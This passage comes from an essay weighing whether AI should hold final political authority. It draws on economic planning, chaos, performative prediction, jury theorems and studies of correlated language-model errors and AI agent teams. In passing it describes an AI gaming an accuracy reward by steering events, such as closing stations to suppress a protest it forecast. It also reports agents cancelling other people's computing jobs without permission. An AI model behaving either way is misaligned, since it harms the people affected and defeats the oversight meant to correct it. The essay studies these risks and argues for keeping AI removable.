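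Attempts to prove that planning is impossible haven't settled the matter either. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, thinks neither Mises nor Hayek gave a conclusive argument that it is impossible in principle. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) offers a formal proof that economic calculation is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every economy and every policy goal, whether the economy could achieve the goal. But a government has to run only one economy. Similarly, engineers successfully check particular programs for endless loops, even though mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no program can do this for every other program.

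### China's famine of 1959 to 1961

China's famine of 1959–1961, the worst failure of central planning on record, involved a fact as simple as the size of a harvest. Most estimates of the death toll range from about 15 million to 45 million. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared compared grain production and death rates across provinces in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959–1961* (2015). For counties, they measured the famine's severity by counting how many people born in each year were still alive at the 1990 census.

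They found that the countryside kept enough grain to avoid a severe famine if it had been divided equally among villages. They also found that more people died in the regions that produced more food per person, the reverse of what one would expect. This pattern appeared only in the famine years.

They attribute this to how the state collected grain. It set quotas in advance, based on what it expected each region to grow, and took a larger share from the more productive regions. When the harvest of 1959 fell short, it did not adjust the quotas. This could cause starvation in the most productive regions first. In a hypothetical example, people in each of two regions need 100 units of grain to survive. The state expects the rich region to grow 300 and the poor one 200, so it sets quotas of 150 and 50, which would leave each with 150. Then both harvests fall by a fifth, to 240 and 160. After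 the state takes its quotas, the rich region has 90 units left and the poor one has 110. People starve in the rich region, although the state could have prevented it by taking 10 fewer units from that region.

Meng, Qian and Yared conclude that inflexible grain collection caused an important part of the deaths, though not all of them. The farmers knew the harvest was poor, but they had no authority to keep their grain.

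Satellites and AI could probably have given the government a good estimate of the harvest within days, but that might not have been enough to prevent the famine. Local officials had exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors, and in the summer of 1959 Mao removed his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticising the policy. After that, honest reports were dangerous. An aligned AI would presumably have listened and cut the quotas, but an AI loyal to Mao might not have. Markets don't reliably prevent famine either. In the 1840s, Ireland exported food while its poor starved because they couldn't afford it.

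### Making society easier to read

A ruler who can't get good information about a society may change the society instead. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott described this as making a society "legible", or easy for officials to record, compare and control. Governments gave people permanent surnames and replaced local measures with standard ones, partly so they could tax everyone. German foresters in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries cleared mixed woodland and planted rows of a single kind of tree, which were easy to count. The first crop grew very well, but later ones did worse because the foresters had removed the undergrowth, insects and fungi that kept the soil healthy, none of which appeared in their accounts. Scott also argued that Soviet collective farms were bad at growing food but made it much easier for the state to find and take.

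Legibility has obvious benefits too. A health service can't trace an epidemic without records, and standard measures protect buyers from cheats.

AI could reduce the pressure to simplify. The foresters needed identical trees because a clerk could keep track of only a few categories, but an AI could track every tree in a mixed wood. It could read a farmer's handwritten letter instead of making her fill in a form. But an AI that had to meet targets would still find some people easier to serve than others. It might close street markets because cash sales leave no record, or move a remote village to a town with better sensors. Its figures would improve, partly because the things it couldn't measure had gone. People who objected would need somewhere to appeal, but if the AI couldn't be removed, they could only ask it to reconsider.

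### Markets, local choice and parliaments

Hayek's argument mainly supports letting people make their own decisions about their own work and property. It is a much weaker argument for parliaments, because legislators in a capital don't know which ships are half empty either, and if they tried to set the price of tin, they would probably do it worse than an AI. Acemoglu (2023) reads Hayek as calling for decentralisation in general, not only for markets. That reading would support town councils and regional governments as well as firms, but it still doesn't show who should hold final authority.

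A handoverist could even accept everything Hayek wrote. An AI with final authority might leave prices alone, let towns run their own affairs and confine itself to preventing violence, as the "Night Watchman" in Alexander's list presumably would. The knowledge problem is an objection to central planning, so it hardly applies to an AI that rules but plans very little. But nobody could hold the AI to this if it later decided to plan more.

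Much of what a government has to weigh also has no price. Mises admitted that the accounts for a waterworks would leave out the beauty of the waterfall it spoiled, except where tourists paid to see it. Governments learn about such things through petitions, newspapers, elections and hearings. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) explains that American agencies must announce a proposed rule and let the public comment, partly because the people it affects often know things the agency doesn't. He suggests that AIs making decisions about AI governance should also have to consider and answer human comments.

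An AI might consult the public better than any agency. It could read a million comments, ask each writer a follow-up question and reply to all of them. But if nobody could remove it from power, it couldn't easily give people a reason to speak frankly or make it safe for them to do so. The economist Amartya Sen argued that no functioning democracy with a fairly free press has ever had a major famine, because its politicians have to face voters and newspapers when people go hungry. If Sen is right, elections help governments use dispersed knowledge more because legislators lose their seats when they ignore well-informed people than because the legislators are well informed themselves.

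## What no ruler can predict

An AI ruler with a sensor on every valve and an honest answer from every farmer would still have to predict the effects of its decisions, and complete knowledge of the present wouldn't always be enough for that.

Some failures of prediction come from missing data, poor theories or slow arithmetic, and a more intelligent ruler could reduce all of these. Comets looked unpredictable until Edmond Halley used Newton's laws to forecast that one would return in about 1758. It appeared on Christmas Day that year. Other failures would remain however intelligent the ruler was, because tiny errors can grow until they make a forecast useless, no machine can reliably answer certain questions about itself, and people change what they do when they hear a prediction.

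### Small errors that grow

In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting points lead to very different results. While an error is still small, it grows roughly like this:

error after time t = initial error × e^(λt)

Here e is about 2.718, and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the growth rate. One of the basic limits on AI that Ganguly (2025) lists is that forecasts fail after a finite time if λ is positive and measurements have finite precision.

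Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day. A forecaster who knows today's temperature to within 0.01 degrees, and can tolerate an error of 5 degrees, can forecast about 18 days ahead. Measurements a million times finer would add only about 40 days, for a total of 58, because a million is about 20 doublings and each takes two days. The real atmosphere is harder to predict, because errors in small gusts grow much faster than errors in whole storms. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks.

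Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, works out the limit on prediction for a simplified pinball table, where a ball bounces without friction between three round posts with a radius of 2 cm, standing 5 cm apart. A ball that arrives slightly off course hits the curved post at a slightly different angle. The bounce doubles that difference, and the ball then travels at least 5 cm in the wrong direction. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error in position by at least 2 × 5 cm ÷ 2 cm = 5.

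At that rate, an error of a tenth of a millimetre exceeds the radius of a post after 4 bounces, and an error the size of an atom reaches 2.4 cm after 12. No intelligence could reliably predict the ball's path much further than that, because in quantum mechanics fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its speed less certain.

Yet some people are very good at pinball. Heninger explains that experts catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up ramps that return it to them, so it rarely enters the chaotic part of the table. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that arguments from chaos tend to imply that humans can't carry out plans either. A reader of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* adds that intelligence works by steering events rather than passively predicting them. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast.

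These replies are good, and chaos alone doesn't show that an AI would govern badly. But they also suggest how a ruler might cope with a society it couldn't predict. The expert makes pinball predictable by holding the ball still, and a ruler could make people more predictable in much the same way, with curfews, travel permits and fixed jobs.

Chaos also leaves many useful forecasts possible. AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger's analysis, notes that the statistics of chaotic motion are often predictable even when the details aren't. Nobody knows whether it will rain in London on a given day ten years from now, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. A health ministry needs to know how many people will break a hip next winter, but it doesn't need to know who they will be. *The Power of Intelligence* acknowledges that a superintelligence might find patterns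 in chaos that people have missed, though it could not recover the information that chaos has made unpredictable.

Averages are less helpful when much depends on one event. On 8 November 1939, Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded there. He had cut his speech short to catch a train because fog was expected to stop him from flying. No forecaster in September could have predicted that fog. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) finds both chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour in people at every scale, from molecules to societies. Nobody knows how much of politics is chaotic.

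### What a machine cannot know about itself

In 1814, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position of everything in the universe and every force acting on it. He wrote that nothing would be uncertain to such an intellect. Wolpert (2007) proved in *Physical limits of inference* that nothing inside the universe could reliably predict all of it, even without chaos.

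A machine that can answer only yes or no cannot correctly answer the question "Will your answer be no?" Wolpert's proof turns this into a question about the world. The machine must answer today whether tomorrow's state of the universe will lie outside the set of states that could occur if it displays "yes" today. If it displays "yes", tomorrow's state will be inside the set, and if it displays "no", tomorrow's state will be outside, so both answers are wrong. Neither unlimited computing power nor writing the correct answer into the program would help.

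These limits matter little for practical forecasting. The machine fails because the question depends on the machine's own answer, and few questions in government work that way. Wolpert also proves that for any one question, some possible device gives the correct answer, and says the limits often aren't relevant. The closest case in politics is an opponent who reads the forecast and does the opposite. If an AI announces which of two roads a smuggler will take, the smuggler can take the other. The AI could avoid this by keeping its forecast secret, but then the public couldn't check its record.

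The philosopher Karl Popper argued more broadly in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the future course of history. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict this growth by scientific methods, because anyone who could say today exactly what scientists will discover in 2050 would already have discovered it. Popper was attacking theories such as Marxism, whose supporters claimed to have found history's laws. He accepted that more modest social predictions could succeed.

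The second step is weaker than it looks, because people can predict that a discovery will come, and roughly what it will do, without knowing its content. In 1939 physicists warned governments about atomic bombs before anyone knew how to build one. The step also applies only to predictions of one's own discoveries. A chemistry teacher can easily predict what a class will find in next week's experiment, and an AI far ahead of human science might be able to predict human discoveries in the same way.

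If an AI governed, its own discoveries would probably matter most, and it couldn't predict those in detail. It might sincerely promise never to abolish elections and then learn something that changed its mind. Human leaders change their minds too, which is one reason people should be able to dismiss them.

### Forecasts that change what happens

A sound bank might lend out £90 million of its £100 million in deposits and keep the rest in cash. If a trusted AI publishes a 2 per cent chance that the bank will fail this month, depositors leave their money where it is, and the forecast is about right. If it publishes 95 per cent, they rush to withdraw, the cash runs out, and that forecast is about right too. The AI therefore can't choose between the two forecasts on accuracy alone, although the second would ruin the bank.

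A forecast can make itself true or false, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains. For example, a traffic app that reports a clear road may send enough drivers there to block it. In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues gave machine learning a general theory of this effect, which they called performative prediction.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy are impossible in general, because people react to them. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the reply that other economists gave in the 1950s. Let R(p) be the chance that an event happens if a forecast of p is published. The forecast is right if R(p) = p. R(0) can't be below 0 and R(1) can't be above 1, so if R has no sudden jumps, R(p) must equal p for at least one value of p, and a public forecast of that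 value will be right.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) goes further and shows how to find calibrated forecasts efficiently, even if people's reactions jump. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Feedback alone therefore doesn't make a society unpredictable.

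Calibrated forecasts can still be useless, as one of Perdomo's examples shows. Suppose an event is always 1 percentage point more likely than the published forecast if that forecast is 50 per cent or lower, and 1 point less likely if it is higher. A forecaster who switches at random between 50 per cent and slightly more is calibrated, but has an average squared error of about 0.25, no better than somebody who tosses a coin. If the forecaster instead always publishes 0, the event happens only 1 per cent of the time, and the error falls to 0.01. The forecaster becomes far more accurate by changing what people do, without learning anything new about them.

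Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate these two ways of forecasting well:

error after publishing = error if people stayed as they are + change in error because people react

Suppose a government rewards an AI for accurately predicting how many people will attend protests. The AI could learn what people are angry about, which would make the first term smaller. Or it could steer the outcome by closing the railway stations and predict that hardly anyone will come, which would make the second term negative. Steering is easier and probably more accurate. An AI that cared about the protesters would not do it, but an AI whose training had put slightly too much weight on accuracy might.

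The resulting mistakes can be hard to detect from the system's own records. If a police AI sends patrols where it expects crime, the patrols record more crime there, and the new records seem to confirm the forecast. Retraining the AI on those records may only bring it to a stable state, where it fits the data it helped create better than any alternative would. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such states to echo chambers. Somebody would need to send patrols elsewhere to find out whether the AI was wrong.

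How far a forecaster can steer people depends on whether those people have an alternative. In a simple model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, a monopoly has the greatest possible power to steer its users, while two firms that offer interchangeable services have none, because users would leave. This supports having more than one source of official forecasts. The model applies much less well to governments, since people can't change country as easily as they change apps.

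### How well people and AI forecast

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well researchers could predict individual lives. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues describe giving 160 teams data on 4,242 American families, with almost 13,000 variables covering a child's life from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent or other carer had lost a job. The organisers showed them the outcomes for half the families and scored their predictions for others.

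On a scale where 0 means guessing the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction, the best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They did only slightly better than a simple model with four variables. These low scores don't prove that lives are unpredictable, because the survey may have left out important factors, a few thousand families is a small sample for machine learning, and the methods date from 2017.

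AI forecasting has improved enormously since then. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of its best human forecasters, called Pros, with a team of the ten best AI forecasters, called bots, on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the scores, where zero is a tie and a negative score means the Pros won.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
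| --- | --- |
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is so small that, if the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce one at least as large about 94 per cent of the time. Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot, but Pros took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

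Metaculus also runs a seasonal cup open to both people and AI systems. An AI won it for the first time in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). De Neufville reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI agents held five of the top ten places in August, before the summer cup ended. De Neufville thought a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on political questions, but now works with an AI forecasting company.

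ForecastBench, another test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Half its questions come from datasets, such as economic statistics and share prices, and the rest from prediction markets and similar platforms. All have yes-or-no answers. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the Metaculus questions are written by hand and can also have numerical or multiple-choice answers. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on market questions, which often need judgement about unusual events.

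The ForecastBench comparison is less reliable than the Metaculus one. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, and the institute has estimated their performance since then statistically. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems are being compared with a two-year-old snapshot of superforecasters' performance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute also acknowledges the problem. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) adds that forecasters on market questions receive the current market price. None of the 527 forecasters on the site, human or AI, convincingly beat that price, so an entrant could have matched nearly all of them by copying it.

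Both tests mostly cover the near future. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that the ForecastBench questions with known answers were skewed towards the shortest time horizons, and each Metaculus season lasts only a few months. AI is now about as good as the best human forecasters over weeks or months. Nobody knows how well it would predict the effects of a pension reform over thirty years, because no model has existed long enough to have a record, and people's long-range record is poor.

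AI may soon forecast much better than people can. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander gives this a probability of about 70 per cent, and gives 30 per cent to the possibility that people are already close to the limit of forecasting accuracy. The case for a low limit comes from a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent for sport and 6 per cent for film takings. Alexander replies that sports leagues try to keep results uncertain, for example by capping salaries, and that forecasts of world politics have more room to improve.

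Alexander also guesses that if a market gave a 50 per cent chance to something that later happened, the best possible AI would on average have given it 54 to 62 per cent. The estimate relies on loose comparisons with chess and past advances in forecasting, and Alexander says it could be completely wrong. An AI that good would be a very valuable adviser, but events would still often surprise it.

### Whether unpredictability is a reason to divide power

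Neither a single ruler nor a committee can foresee the results of big decisions, so their unpredictability doesn't show that nobody should have the power to make them alone. Ten people watching the pinball are no better than one at predicting its thirteenth bounce, and a careless parliamentary report can start a bank run. Wolpert's theorem also applies to groups. His *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) considers adding a second predictor for the questions the first can't answer, and an overseer to choose between them. The three together count as one device, which also has a question it can't answer.

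The argument also needs the premise that divided power is better at finding and correcting mistakes. Popper supplied something close to it in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He thought Plato had misled political philosophy by asking who should rule, and that it should ask instead how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage. He valued democracy because it lets people remove a government without bloodshed. Handoverists mostly still ask who should rule, and answer that the most capable AI should.

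Being able to correct mistakes can matter more than making few of them. Suppose an AI gets one major decision in twenty wrong, and each mistake lasts 40 years because nobody can overrule it. A parliament gets one in five wrong, but the next government reverses each mistake after five years. On average, each decision by the AI then causes two years of bad policy, compared with one year for the parliament.

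A handoverist could fairly object that an aligned AI would look for its own errors and might fix them within a year, while bad laws can survive for decades in a democracy. On these numbers, the AI would do worse than parliament only if it failed to notice about half its mistakes.

But the example assumes that every mistake does the same harm and ends after 40 years. An AI is least likely to notice that its aims are wrong or that its forecasts are self-fulfilling, and these mistakes could affect everything it does for as long as it rules. Correcting them requires someone with different information and the power to act on it.

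Voters may not be very good at deciding which governments to remove. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) that Americans punish the president's party for droughts and floods that no president could have prevented. If they are right, elections remove some good governments and keep some bad ones. Popper's case can still hold, because voters who choose badly can choose again a few years later. But elections would correct mistakes slowly and unreliably, and some of an AI's advantage in judgement would be real.

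Popper's question also supports less division of power than people often suppose. In a 1988 article for *The Economist*, he preferred two large parties to proportional representation, partly because coalitions make it hard for voters to throw a government out. A strong government that faced few vetoes could satisfy him if voters could dismiss it. But some division of power is still necessary, because removal works only if the government doesn't control everyone who counts the votes, reports its failures and makes it leave. An AI with broad powers could pass the same test if people could dismiss it without its cooperation, but Alexander's fifth version of handover would fail because the AI decides everything.

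The premise fails completely for mistakes that nobody survives. Elections are no use after an engineered plague has killed everyone, so preventing one depends on foresight and caution. If an AI were much better than people at spotting such dangers, that would be a strong reason to listen to it, and perhaps to let it block certain experiments. It would be a weaker reason to make the AI irremovable, because people could not predict what it would later learn or do.

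## When many judges beat one capable judge

A group can make fewer mistakes than any of its members would make alone. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when this happens. His jury theorem covers choices between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same better-than-even chance of choosing correctly, and that the votes are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Under these conditions a majority is right more often than any single member, and its chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows.

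For an odd number n of voters who are each right with probability p, the chance that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for every k greater than n/2

Each term is the chance that exactly k voters are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose those k voters. If three voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, all three are right 21.6 per cent of the time and exactly two are right 43.2 per cent of the time, so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. A majority of 11 such voters is right about 75 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 98 per cent of the time, which beats one judge who is right 95 per cent of the time. But if each of the 101 voters were right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority would be right about 2 per cent of the time.

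Now suppose that on one question in five, all 101 voters follow the same cue, such as a newspaper report that is right 60 per cent of the time. Each voter is still right 60 per cent of the time overall, but the majority's accuracy falls to (0.8 × 98) + (0.2 × 60), or about 90 per cent, so the single judge is more accurate. Even a million voters would reach only 92 per cent. The majority and the judge are equally accurate when the voters follow the cue on about one question in thirteen.

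A secret ballot doesn't prevent common-cause failures, in which many jurors err for the same reason. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, jurors who never speak to one another still hear the same witnesses and share a language and many assumptions. Their votes may well be independent once the evidence is fixed, so one way to save the jury theorem is to apply it separately to each possible body of shared evidence. But when the evidence includes a convincing liar, most jurors will probably be wrong, and a larger jury is then more likely to convict an innocent person. *Jury Theorems* concludes that larger groups may well be more reliable than smaller ones, but that even a huge group can be wrong.

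The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer, so it can help a legislature decide whether a dam will hold but not whether orchards matter more than lawns.

### Giving a better judge more votes

When some voters are better than others, counting each vote equally wastes information. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published the best rule for independent voters in 1982. If the two options start out equally likely and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, each vote should have the weight

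weight = log(p / (1 − p))

If a voter is right 60 per cent of the time, her vote multiplies the odds in favour of her option over the other option by 60/40, or 1.5. A second independent vote like hers multiplies the odds by 1.5 again. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so the group can weight each vote by the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right and add up the weights on each side. Someone who guesses at random gets a weight of zero, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because their vote is evidence for the other option.

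A judge who is right 95 per cent of the time has odds of 19 to 1, so her vote should count for about seven votes from people who are each right 60 per cent of the time. On a committee with four such people, she should decide everything. Giving each member one vote would cut the committee's accuracy from 95 per cent to about 80. But if she votes alongside 101 of them, she should lose whenever at least 55 disagree with her. Weighting the votes this way gives the right answer about 99 per cent of the time, which is better than either the judge or the other voters alone.

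An AI that was right 99.99 per cent of the time would count for about 23 of these voters. It should win every vote in a cabinet of a dozen people, which is a point in favour of handover. But 62 of the 101 voters could still overrule it, so even a far better judge shouldn't automatically have the only vote.

To set the weights, people need to know how often each judge is right on decisions of the same kind. They could measure this for tax fraud cases, but could hardly do so for pension reform. The rule also gives a crowd too much weight if its members tend to make the same mistakes, and it assumes that a judge who did well on past questions is still trying to answer correctly.

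### Diverse groups and groups of the best

Members of a group can also solve problems by building on one another's work. In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page simulated this with a ring of possible solutions, each with a random value of up to 100. Each problem solver had its own three distances to look ahead, say 2, 5 and 9 places, and moved whenever it found a higher value. When one got stuck, the next continued from there. Ten solvers chosen at random reached about 94.5 on average, while the ten that did best alone reached about 92.6. The best solvers tended to look ahead by similar distances, so they got stuck in similar places.

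Hong and Page also proved a theorem. It assumes that every solver gets stuck somewhere, that for every imperfect solution somebody can find an improvement, and that one type of solver is best on average. If the pool of candidates is large enough, the top scorers will all be copies of that type. Adding copies doesn't help, because they all get stuck in the same places. A large enough random group contains every type, so it always finds the best solution.

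The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem is nearly trivial. Without its technicalities, it compares one solver who sometimes gets stuck with a group that, by assumption, never does. She also argued that the theorem has nothing to do with Hong and Page's simulation, and that the simulation doesn't support the social lessons they drew from it. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, a reply to Thompson, calls her mathematical criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity, but says her discussion of how much the result depends on choosing people at random has considerable value. Both sides can be right, since a valid proof may add little to its assumptions.

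The dispute matters because Hélène Landemore built part of her case for democracy on the theorem. In *Democratic Reason* (2013) she argued that large groups usually contain more ways of thinking than small ones, so a large, inclusive assembly should usually make better decisions than a few of the ablest people. But a larger assembly may not be more diverse, since a thousand lawyers may have few ways of thinking that a hundred lack. Hong and Page also assume that all solvers agree on the value of each solution, while legislators often disagree about whether a change is an improvement.

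Human experts differ from one another, so comparing them to copies is unfair, but the comparison fits AI rather well. A government staffed by thousands of copies of the most capable model would closely resemble Hong and Page's group of the best. Adding people, however diverse, would help such a group only if they could improve some of the solutions where it got stuck.

### Whether many AIs are many judges

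Using models from several companies may not solve the problem of copies, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase.

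Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes a panel of AI judges is worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of models would be worth more than 2.6. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different smaller models making rough numerical estimates, which makes 30 of them worth 1.65 votes.

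People share errors too. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes in Kohli's tests, roughly twice as many as the models. But the tests probably favoured the humans, because the majority view of 100 annotators determined which answers counted as correct.

The table compares majority votes with the best single judge in Kohli's three tests and in two other studies. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) had AI classify the speakers at city council meetings.

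| Task | Judges | Majority | Best single judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 9 models | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same task with other sentences | 9 models | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 models | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 models | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Classifying council speakers | 1 model, used in 3 ways | 87.7% | 86.7% |

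The result for Colombian law matters most for government. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, so a wrong answer could easily win the vote. Three versions of a single model produced the small gain in the last row because each received different examples or a different part of the recording. Between 24 and 30 per cent of each version's errors were ones that neither of the others made. If the three had been fully independent, their majority would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. Giving judges different evidence may therefore help more than buying models from different companies.

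Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. When they asked one model the same question repeatedly, the typical correlation between its errors was almost 1, so a parliament of copies would be close to a single judge. For openly available models from different families it was about 0.6. In their mathematical model, the error rate of an unlimited majority falls only to

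lowest error rate = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where p is each judge's accuracy, ρ is the correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each judge is right 80 per cent of the time and ρ is 0.6, infinitely many judges would still be wrong about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for one.

Even this may be too optimistic about the worst cases, where every voter is wrong and no vote can produce the right answer. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent, whereas the correlations between pairs of models predicted that they would all fail on only about 2 per cent. But 17 problems is a small sample.

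Agreement among AI advisers is therefore less reassuring than it seems. When Kohli's nine models all agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time. Equally accurate independent judges who all agreed would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. Disagreement is normal even in excellent panels, according to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026). If 20 independent advisers are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is almost always right, but at least two advisers dissent on about 61 per cent of questions. If 20 AI ministers hardly ever disagreed on hard questions, they would probably be making the same mistakes.

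### Teams in which nobody looks after the whole

Votes are only part of government. Most officials work on one part of a larger job, and two experiments in the autumn of 2026 tested AI agents working this way.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine copies of the same model. In the team, a manager divided the work into eight parts, and eight programmers each did one. One task was to build software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Since 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, catching enough of them would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between catching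 enough cases and staying within budget.

The researchers repeated this about 30 times for each model and arrangement. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. But the gap didn't consistently widen with ability. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17.

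Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, and less likely to try to fix it when they saw that it missed sick patients. The gap averaged 24 points across all five models, but fell to 4 once the researchers allowed for whether anyone had tested the software, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Diffusion of responsibility explains the news task less well, since the same behaviours accounted for only about 16 per cent of the gap there, and even that could have been chance.

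Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down what a safe system had to do and make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software. In the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. The lead had one specific duty within a team, which makes the role closer to a hospital safety inspector who can order repairs than to a ruler, though a handoverist could take it as evidence for putting one party in charge.

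*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served everyone with a team in which each person had their own agent, using 77 scenarios in four simulated settings. In one setting, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers wanted to get their changes into a product before a deadline, and in a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a full clinic. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 as percentages of the best possible outcome.

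| Setting | One shared agent | An agent for each person | Separate agents with the best remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | Above the shared agent in groups of 4 and 8 |
| Programmers' deadline | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 95% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and the shared agent honoured a particular person's request about twice as often as the team did. In the team, the person's agent nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent had received it before ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases. With Opus 5, blocking orders until the ordering agent had read its messages fixed 73 per cent of the failed attempts.

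The causes differed between settings. In the computing task, many agents in large groups never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in groups of four to 10 per cent in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per session, while Opus 5 agents never did.

The remedies weaken the case for a single agent. A leader helped with the computing budget by telling the others to put the most valuable jobs first. But the clinic needed only better instructions, such as one to book urgent patients before ending the call, and the programmers' agents did well without a leader once they knew the order of priority. If somebody writes good common rules, separate agents could therefore beat one agent serving everyone.

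These experiments are better at revealing how groups fail than at predicting how often governments would. The researchers could say which arrangement was better because they had decided how much each job was worth, which politicians often disagree about. The shared agent had no reason to favour anybody, and nobody tried to bribe or alter it. Each session ended with its task, so the studies could not show whether a group would learn from its failures or whether people could remove a bad coordinator. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. Still, government officials also fail to read messages and assume that a problem belongs to another department, so these failures are plausible in a divided government.

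### Accuracy and safety

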